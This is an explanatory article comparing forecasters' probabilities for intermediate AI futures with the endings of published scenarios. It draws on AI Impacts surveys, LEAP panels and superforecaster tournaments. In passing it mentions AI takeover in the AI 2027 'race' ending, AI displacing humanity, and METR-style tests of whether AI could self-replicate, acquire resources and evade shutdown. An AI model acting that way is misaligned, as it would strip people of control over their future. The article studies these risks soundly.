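# Intermediate AI futures: what forecasters expect and what published scenarios depict

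## What is an intermediate AI outcome, and how does a scenario differ from a forecast?

An intermediate AI outcome is a future with advanced artificial intelligence that falls between a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent disempowerment and a radical flourishing of humanity. Forecasters, including surveyed AI researchers, panels of experienced predictors and users of prediction websites, tend to give such futures a combined probability of more than 50%. A scenario describes in detail one way events could unfold, and most of the best-known scenarios end in disaster or triumph.

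In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. On average they gave 23% to "extremely good", 29% to "on balance good", 21% to "more or less neutral", 18% to "on balance bad" and 9% to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the last (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story of the arrival of superhuman AI, with two endings. In the "race" ending the AI takes over, and in the "slowdown" ending humans stay in control and things turn out well. Neither ending depicts mixed or roughly neutral effects, although the surveyed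 researchers put about two thirds of their probability on the three answers between the extremes.

An intermediate future may be much better than the present, much worse, or so different that people would struggle to compare the two. The lower boundary is a matter of choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, part of a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), defines a major catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of the world population. An AI disaster that killed a billion people would meet that definition, but it would still be an intermediate outcome if the survivors recovered and kept control of their future. This is an uncomfortable result of drawing the line at extinction or permanent disempowerment. The upper boundary is vaguer. AI Impacts illustrated "extremely good" with "rapid growth in human flourishing", and one respondent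 might choose that answer for a century of strong growth and better medicine, while another might reserve it for something close to paradise.

### Good, large and recognisable

People who argue about intermediate outcomes often fail to distinguish how good a future is, how large the change is, and whether civilisation recognisably continues. The AI Impacts question measures only how good the result is. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, used the same question and scored the answers from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad). A score of 0 fits a world that AI has hardly changed as well as it fits one that AI has changed radically, with gains and losses that cancel out.

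For the size of the change, LEAP uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by the breadth of their effects, whether welcome or not. Credit cards stand at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts questioned in April and May 2026 gave on average a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, with another 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. That makes 70% for an invention at least as important as electricity. The same panel's views on whether AI will do good were mixed. Of the experts, 57.5% expected a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought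 people would get worse at forming meaningful relationships. A future in which AI matters as much as electricity, and people think better and get on worse, would be enormous in size and middling in value. (The panel did not ask about that combination, so its answers give no probability for it.)

LEAP's forecasts of life satisfaction support the same conclusion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists expected AI to bring large, measurable health and economic gains. Yet most groups' median forecasts for life satisfaction worldwide, normally measured on a scale from 0 to 10, rose only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced, and none passed 6.1. Some respondents doubted that the new wealth would be widely shared, and some foresaw a "crisis in human purpose".

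The question of whether civilisation recognisably continues comes from *Five Worlds of AI*, where the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak used it to separate two of their five imagined futures from the rest.

| World | How good | How large | Recognisably continues? | Intermediate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Limited effects, good and bad | Like nuclear power | Yes | Yes |
| Futurama | Large benefit on the whole | Like the industrial revolution | Yes | Yes |
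| AI-Dystopia | Markedly worse | Like the industrial revolution | Yes | Yes, unless permanent |
| Singularia | Utopia under benevolent AI | Like the arrival of a new species | No | No |
| Paperclipalypse | Human extinction | Like the arrival of a new species | No | No |

Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions but differ in who gains. Aaronson and Barak write that some people could call a given future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia, much as people disagree today about whether modern prosperity outweighs inequality. AI-Dystopia is hard to classify under the definition of an intermediate outcome. A surveillance state that people can eventually overthrow is intermediate, but one that a small elite has made permanent looks more like permanent disempowerment.

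In the table, the worlds that break with civilisation as we know it are also the best and the worst ones, but a radical break need not be extremely good or bad. Commenting on the essay, the physicist John Preskill asked where the world was in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it could fall under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards such a life as heaven, hell or neither. Another commenter said the essay left out a future in which civilisation changes fast and dramatically, and whether the result is good or bad remains a matter of opinion. Both would be intermediate outcomes in which little of present-day life survives.

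### What forecasters and scenario writers claim

A probabilistic forecast is a claim about how likely an outcome is. If the possible outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every case, their probabilities must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others. A single forecast is hard to refute, since events with a 20% chance do happen. But over many forecasts, anyone can check whether the events a forecaster gave a 20% chance happened about one time in five.

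Unlike forecasters, scenario writers usually don't claim to describe the most likely outcome. Climate researchers have worked with scenarios for decades and make this distinction explicitly. For the IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, a forecast indicates the outcome that its makers consider most likely, while scenarios are "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". A scenario has to be coherent, internally consistent and plausible. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, scenarios are used to give a view of what follows from particular developments and actions.

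Writers on AI do not always keep scenarios and forecasts separate. *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy but described itself as one of many possible futures, and Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* said it can be read as either a forecast or speculative fiction. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes to *AI 2027* that the story's timing is roughly their mode, the single most likely value. Their medians for the arrival of artificial general intelligence were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035.

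The most likely scenario can still be unlikely. Suppose a scenario needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the steps before it have happened. The whole scenario then has about an 11% chance (0.8^10), but it may still be more likely than any other equally detailed scenario. Now suppose that one particular path to catastrophe has a 15% chance, and that thirteen quite different intermediate futures have a 5% chance each. A writer who picks the most likely single path will depict the catastrophe, while a forecaster who adds up the intermediate futures will give them a combined 65% chance, even though the two agree on every probability.

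Forecasting questions sometimes include scenarios, and the answers then need careful wording. LEAP asked its panelists about three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected that the organisers had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario happening, when the question was which scenario would best match reality. The real future will differ in detail from all three, so a scenario can have a 40% chance of being the closest match and almost no chance of coming true as written. The commenter reports that the Forecasting Research Institute agreed to correct the reporting.

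### Why a set of scenarios is not a sample

Readers can't estimate how likely a future is by counting the scenarios that depict it, because scenario writers don't draw futures at random in proportion to their probability. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the large climate scenario databases as "ensembles of opportunity", unstructured collections of whatever modelling teams produced for their own purposes. A team that contributes many scenarios can dominate the statistics. According to the paper, the IPCC left 13 scenarios from one modelling group out of the emission statistics in its special report on 1.5 °C of warming because their emissions were nearly the same and would have skewed the results, but kept them for other parts of the analysis.

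AI scenarios are fewer, and their authors choose them more deliberately. Aaronson and Barak chose to concentrate on extreme cases and declined to give probabilities. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, starts from two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several control it. It builds five core scenarios on these and gives each one two paths, for ten endings. The number of endings with gradual progress depends on this design, so it doesn't indicate how likely gradual progress is. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, as the most plausible continuation, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict something more hopeful. They never forecast that the two were equally likely. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,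 treats the race ending as the only realistic one of the two.

### Who the forecasters are and how their answers combine

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the AI Impacts survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) caution that the AI research experts they surveyed may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI's course. Superforecasters are generally not AI experts, but they were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics, in which the organisers scored each participant's probabilities against what later happened.

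A forecasting platform is a website where users enter probabilities or dates for published questions and revise them as news comes in. The site combines these entries into a running group forecast. AI researchers cite Metaculus most often, and its forecasts can change quickly. Grace and colleagues report that its median year for the arrival of general human-level or transformative AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

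The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. If five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%, because the one very high answer raises the mean a lot but not the median.

The choice between means and medians matters for intermediate outcomes. The five means in the AI Impacts survey add up to 100%, as they must if each respondent's answers do. The five medians, from extremely good to extremely bad, are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%. Summing the three middle medians therefore gives 60%, while subtracting the two outer medians from 100% gives 85%. With the means, both methods give 68%. An estimate for the middle should use either the means or the median of respondents' totals for the three middle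 outcomes, though the latter requires the individual answers.

### The middle share, the depicted share and the gap

The middle share is the probability that a forecaster or group assigns to intermediate outcomes. The depicted share is the percentage of scenarios in a stated set of published scenarios that end in an intermediate outcome. The gap is the middle share minus the depicted share, in percentage points.

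For example, if forecasters gave a 65% probability to an intermediate outcome, and two of ten published scenarios ended in one, the depicted share would be 20% and the gap would be 45 percentage points.

If the ten scenarios were random draws from the forecasters' distribution, the probability of two or fewer intermediate endings would be about 1 in 200, so chance is a poor explanation. Either the writers choose endings for reasons other than likelihood, or they disagree with the forecasters about what is likely, or both. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, or that the writers are wrong. The forecasters may have misjudged the future, and a writer may have good reasons to describe an outcome that has a 5% chance.

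The number also depends on how scenarios are counted. One further publication has five endings, all of them intermediate. Adding it to the ten scenarios as five separate scenarios raises the depicted share to 47% and cuts the gap to 18 points, while adding it as one leaves a gap of 38 points. Researchers at CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, object to any such count because they consider descriptive statistics "simply not very meaningful" when a database mixes different research questions and assumptions. That seems too strong for a comparison that does not use the count to estimate probabilities, but it is a good reason to always state which scenarios are included and how they are counted.

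Both shares also have to refer to the same futures. AI Impacts told its survey respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. That rules out AI-Fizzle, so scenarios in which AI stalls would not be a fair match for their answers. The time horizons have to match too. The respondents were judging the long run, while a story that stops in 2030 with society shaken but intact has an intermediate ending only because its author stopped there.

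## How much probability do AI researchers give to intermediate outcomes?

On average, AI researchers gave intermediate outcomes a 61% probability in 2022 and 68% in 2023. Both figures come from AI Impacts surveys that used the same question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the question's full wording. Only the two extreme answers included examples, so respondents decided for themselves what an "on balance good" or "more or less neutral" future would look like.

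### Who answered

*AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports that 355 machine learning researchers answered the outcome question in 2016 and nearly four times as many did not. In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Grace and colleagues report that 738 people took part (17% of those contacted) and 559 of them answered the outcome question. In 2023, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at six leading venues instead of two. Of those contacted, 2,778 took part (15%), and 2,704 answered the question.

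A 15% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying $50 for about 16 minutes and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Just 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the survey did not mainly attract people already absorbed in the subject.

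Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, so their lower response rate may have slightly reduced the share of probability given to intermediate outcomes, but they made up only about one in ten of the researchers in either group.

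Of the people contacted in 2023, 85% did not take part. Their views would have to differ greatly from respondents' views to bring the average probability of intermediate outcomes among everyone contacted below 50%. They would have to give these outcomes less than 47% on average, 21 points below the respondents' average.

### Why the averages and the medians differ

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
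|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| **Middle share (three middle answers)** | **61%** | **68%** | – |

(The 2022 means add up to 99% because of rounding.)

Most of the increase in the middle share came from a fall in the mean probability given to the worst answer, "extremely bad", from 14% to 9%. The proportion of respondents who gave that answer at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With this many respondents, the five-point drop in the mean is probably too large to be sampling noise, but the change of venues could have contributed to it. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the rest, but the comparison they print covers when AI will reach various milestones,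 not how good or bad the result will be. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both years, so much of the fall in the mean must have come from respondents who gave it more than 5%.

The 2023 medians add up to only 75% because each outcome's median is calculated separately, and the respondent in the middle for one outcome may not be in the middle for another. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two, each person's answers add up to 100%, but every outcome has a median of 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. The medians' total falls short in this way when a few people give an outcome far more probability than everyone else does.

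The medians add up to 25 points less than the means, and 13 of those points come from "extremely good", which has a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. At least half of the researchers gave that answer 10% or less, but a minority gave it much more, which raised the mean. The three middle answers together account for only eight of the 25 points.

The middle share also remains large without the "more or less neutral" answer, an outcome some writers consider hardly possible once machines can do everything. If we drop that answer and rescale the other four to 100%, "on balance good" and "on balance bad" still total 59%.

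### What individual researchers expect

The mean of 68% does not show how much researchers agree. It could result from every researcher giving intermediate outcomes 68%, or from about two thirds being certain of an intermediate outcome and the rest being certain of either paradise or extinction. Most respondents were not certain of any of these outcomes. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both extremes, and 58% gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones.

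Grace and colleagues do not report how many respondents put most of their probability on intermediate outcomes. The anonymised answers are public, and anyone can analyse them with open-source code by Tom Adamczewski, which AI Impacts introduced in a December 2024 post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

The mean probability given to intermediate outcomes was 68%, which implies that at least 36% of the researchers gave them more than half of their probability. The share would be exactly 36% if those researchers all answered 100% and everyone else answered 50%. The real share is probably much higher, because the median probabilities for the two extremes were only 10% and 5%.

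Researchers who put most of the probability on intermediate outcomes, such as "on balance good", may well still expect a world very different from the present one. AI Impacts also asked random subsets of the respondents what would follow once HLMI existed. The median probability that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance by a factor of ten, was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%.

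Many of the respondents' worries also concern damage short of extinction. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening economic inequality. A ruler with permanent control might count as a catastrophe, but false information and inequality mostly belong under "on balance bad". Grace and colleagues point out that the ratings can't be used to tell whether people considered a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous, so they can't be turned into probabilities.

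### When the question is about extinction

The mean of 9% for "extremely bad" looks low compared with the same researchers' answers about extinction. AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three differently worded questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, close to the median of 5% for "extremely bad", but the means were 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4%. These higher means are odd because the "extremely bad" category includes extinction, which is the survey's own example of such an outcome.

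Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but not for the means. Part of the difference may be justified, because the extinction questions were not conditional on HLMI and so also covered disasters caused by less capable AI, and because some respondents may regard disempowerment as only "on balance bad". But the wording probably matters too, and offering five ready-made answers may lead respondents to put more probability on the middle ones. If we replace the 9% for "extremely bad" with the means from the extinction questions and keep the 23% for "extremely good", the middle share for 2023 falls to between 58% and 63%, which is still a majority but would remove most or all of the increase since 2022.

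Grace and colleagues print two conflicting tables on whether researchers who have thought harder about the subject give less probability to intermediate outcomes. In one, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of such machines gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes is 5% among people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. Neither table is a good basis for a conclusion until someone checks them against the raw data.

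### Earlier polls

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts almost the same question in 2012 and 2013, before the AI Impacts surveys, and 170 of about 550 people replied. Their definition of HLMI was easier to meet, because a machine only had to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also labelled the worst answer "existential catastrophe", whereas the AI Impacts surveys gave human extinction as an example. The table shows the means.

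| Group | Replies | Extremely good | Middle share | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 17% | 64% | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 28% | 49% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 24% | 58% | 18% |

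The share of probability given to intermediate outcomes differed by up to 23 points between groups of experts. People who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, gave more than half of their probability to the two extremes. They also supplied 42% of the replies, which pulled the overall middle share down to 58%. Müller and Bostrom recruited their two more theoretical groups from conferences they had organised or hosted, and their invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, so these two groups were hardly typical of AI researchers.

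The 100 most cited authors are the closest match to the people AI Impacts surveyed later, and the two groups gave similar answers. The most cited authors gave 20% to "extremely good", 72% to the middle and 8% to "extremely bad", while AI Impacts' respondents gave 23%, 68% and 9% in 2023. Only 29 of the most cited authors replied, so some of the agreement may be chance, but the comparison gives little reason to think that a decade of progress in AI had moved technical researchers' probability from the middle to the extremes.

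The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, covered 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues quote its medians, which were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2% from the best outcome to the worst. These also add up to only 75%, so they can't show the share given to intermediate outcomes, but they can be compared with the medians from other rounds. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 and 2019 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every AI Impacts round. However, the proportion of researchers who gave "extremely bad" at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts.

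### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that the results "should be out soon" in a reply to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described them as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, and the FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026. The most recent middle share for AI researchers therefore dates from October 2023.

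Other surveys suggest that researchers' mood has darkened since then. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, questioned 76 AI practitioners in 2025, most of them in Europe, and found that 51% viewed AI's future impact on society negatively. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, so the sample is small and far from random. In November 2026 Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, only 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, though both newer results are gloomier than one would expect from the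 2023 survey, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. (That 68% is a proportion of people, and it matches the middle share only by coincidence.)

None of this shows how the middle share has changed. Researchers could have moved probability from "on balance good" to "on balance bad", which would leave the middle share unchanged, or from either of those to "extremely bad", which would reduce it. A rating scale can't distinguish these cases. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 52% were "somewhat optimistic" about where AI would end up and 15% were "somewhat pessimistic". Both a professor who expected modest benefits and one who gave utopia 60% and extinction 40% could choose "somewhat optimistic".

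### "A 5% chance of extinction"

People who cite these surveys often mention only the median probability for the worst outcome. AlexChalk, for example, summarized the 2023 survey as a median of about 5% for "extremely bad outcomes like human extinction". By March 2023 the figure was common enough for AI Impacts to warn that it is not the share of researchers who expect such outcomes. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the respondents gave such outcomes a probability of 10% or more.

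Some press coverage, such as VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, began with the dates by which machines might outperform people rather than with extinction. Even in the abstract of their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues leave out how respondents divided probability among the five answers. They report how many leaned towards good or bad outcomes, and that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

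Worst-case numbers from individuals attract the same attention. In September 2026 CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, based on one person's estimate. Such a number may be accurate and important, since a 5% or 10% chance of extinction would be an enormous risk. But it doesn't describe the remaining 90% or 95%, which readers can easily mistake for the chance that all goes well. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes, the category that people quote, and another 18% to outcomes that were bad on balance.

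## How much do superforecasters, expert panels and forecasting platforms give them?

The forecasting platform Metaculus gave intermediate outcomes a probability of about 64% in mid-2025, and two small betting markets put it between 50% and 57%. Superforecasters and expert panels have no comparable total, because organisers usually ask them about single events, such as human extinction by 2100 or economic growth in 2050. Their answers still limit how much probability intermediate outcomes can have, and they describe those outcomes in far more detail than a label like "on balance good".

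### Upper limits from a tournament about disaster

The institute that now runs LEAP organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of them specialists in AI. They estimated how likely various disasters were, then argued about the estimates in teams and revised them. A summary that Hadshar co-wrote with the organisers gives the median forecasts about AI.

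| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 leaves 97% for every other future, and the superforecasters' 0.38% leaves 99.6%. These are only upper limits on the middle share, because the tournament's questions about catastrophic and existential risk did not separate a radical flourishing of humanity from an ordinary good century. Of two superforecasters who both gave extinction 0.38%, one could have given paradise a 60% chance and the other 5%, which would make their middle shares about 40% and 95%. The limits are also slightly too high, because an AI that took permanent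 control and left billions of people alive would count as neither event in the table.

Among the superforecasters, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was less than a fifth of the median for a catastrophe, and among the AI experts it was a quarter. This comparison is rough because it uses medians, but it suggests that these forecasters thought an AI catastrophe would most likely leave survivors, possibly billions of them. Many such catastrophes would be intermediate outcomes, although one that left only 6,000 people alive would hardly count.

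Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, and people may not try hard if they will never gain or lose anything by their answer. For questions beyond 2030 the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers rewarded accurate predictions. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but there were only five of them. Hadshar warns against reading much into this, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together.

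A follow-up survey tested whether the low estimates of extinction reflected doubt that advanced AI would arrive. It asked participants to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Even under that assumption, both medians leave at least 94% for outcomes other than extinction.

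### Bad outcomes short of extinction

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed up the tournament with an "adversarial collaboration", a joint project between people who disagree. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. The concerned experts were recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and discussing, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned experts.

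The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so neither group represents experts or forecasters in general. The definition of existential catastrophe was also narrow, requiring either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. It would not include a permanent dictatorship over a rich and populous world.

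At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about less extreme outcomes. One question covered three bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, or a fall in average life evaluation below 4 out of 10. (The world average in 2025 was 5.44 on the 0-to-10 scale that LEAP uses.) The medians show when each group expected one of these outcomes to happen.

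| First bad outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The two groups nearly agree over a thousand years and differ mostly on extinction and timing. The median probability that AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the skeptics. The skeptics gave a higher median than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, for a large drop in well-being because people misuse AI. Almost all of the skeptics' 7.6% for bad outcomes before 2100 is for outcomes that are not existential. Subtracting existential outcomes from the concerned group's figure leaves about 15 percentage points. Both non-existential figures are approximate, since the skeptics' four medians in the table add up to almost 110%.

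The survey also allows a rough lower limit on the middle share by 2100. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Skeptics gave a median probability of 10% that nobody develops it this century and 20.4% that people develop it but do not widely deploy it. Adding their 7.5% for bad but non-existential outcomes gives about 38%. The concerned group's figures for the same three outcomes were 12%, 4% and 15%, which add up to about 31%. Most of the remaining probability goes to futures in which powerful AI spreads and everything goes fine. Those futures could range from a comfortable century to near paradise, so the middle share lies somewhere between 38% and nearly 100% for the skeptics, and between 31% and 80% for the concerned group.

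Another answer in the same survey could conflict with the concerned group's range. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never". If that shift counts as permanent disempowerment, the median concerned participant thinks catastrophe is more likely than not by mid-century, and their middle share is below 50%. But some participants said they would not necessarily regard the shift as bad, and someone who expects humans to hand over power willingly and live well afterwards might not call it disempowerment.

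The two groups are unlikely to converge soon. Participants searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For a typical skeptic and concerned participant, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average, mostly because the concerned participant would lower their estimate a little if no such evidence appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what has happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived.

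### How large AI's effects will be by 2040

LEAP covers a much wider range of effects than the tournament did. For 2040, its experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (electricity) on the Technological Richter Scale, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave almost the same chances: 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The experts gave the remaining 30%, and the superforecasters about 35%, to level 7 or below, where AI would matter no more than credit cards did.

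The scale measures how large an effect is, not whether it is good or bad, but the experts' answers still limit how much probability the extremes can have. Human extinction would surely count as an effect of the largest size, and radical human flourishing presumably would too. If both belong only on level 10, the experts give intermediate outcomes at least 89% for 2040. If level 9 could also include some extreme outcomes, that minimum falls to 65%.

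Both groups had raised their forecasts since the panel first answered the question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 the single most likely result grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most popular choice changed from level 7 to level 8. After nine months of AI progress, many people had moved from level 7 (credit cards) to level 8 (electricity), but far fewer had come to think that AI would most likely rival the rise of our species by 2040.

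A large middle share for 2040 may show only that most of the experts expect the decisive developments later. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, AI had to outperform a strong professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI before 2040. The middle share for 2040 therefore can't be compared directly with the 68% that AI researchers gave to intermediate outcomes in the long run.

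The experts' views also vary widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. Still, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of hard questions in mathematics. Some shorter-term forecasts may prove too cautious. METR measures how long people would need to do the longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best result to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey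 had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI is advancing faster than the panel assumed, the panel's forecasts for a world of rapid progress are more useful than its overall forecasts.

### What forecasters expect if progress is fast

In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about harms under each scenario in May and June 2026, and about benefits in June and July. The table gives the experts' medians.

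| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 (nearly $21 billion in 2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (now 79) | 85 | 95 |

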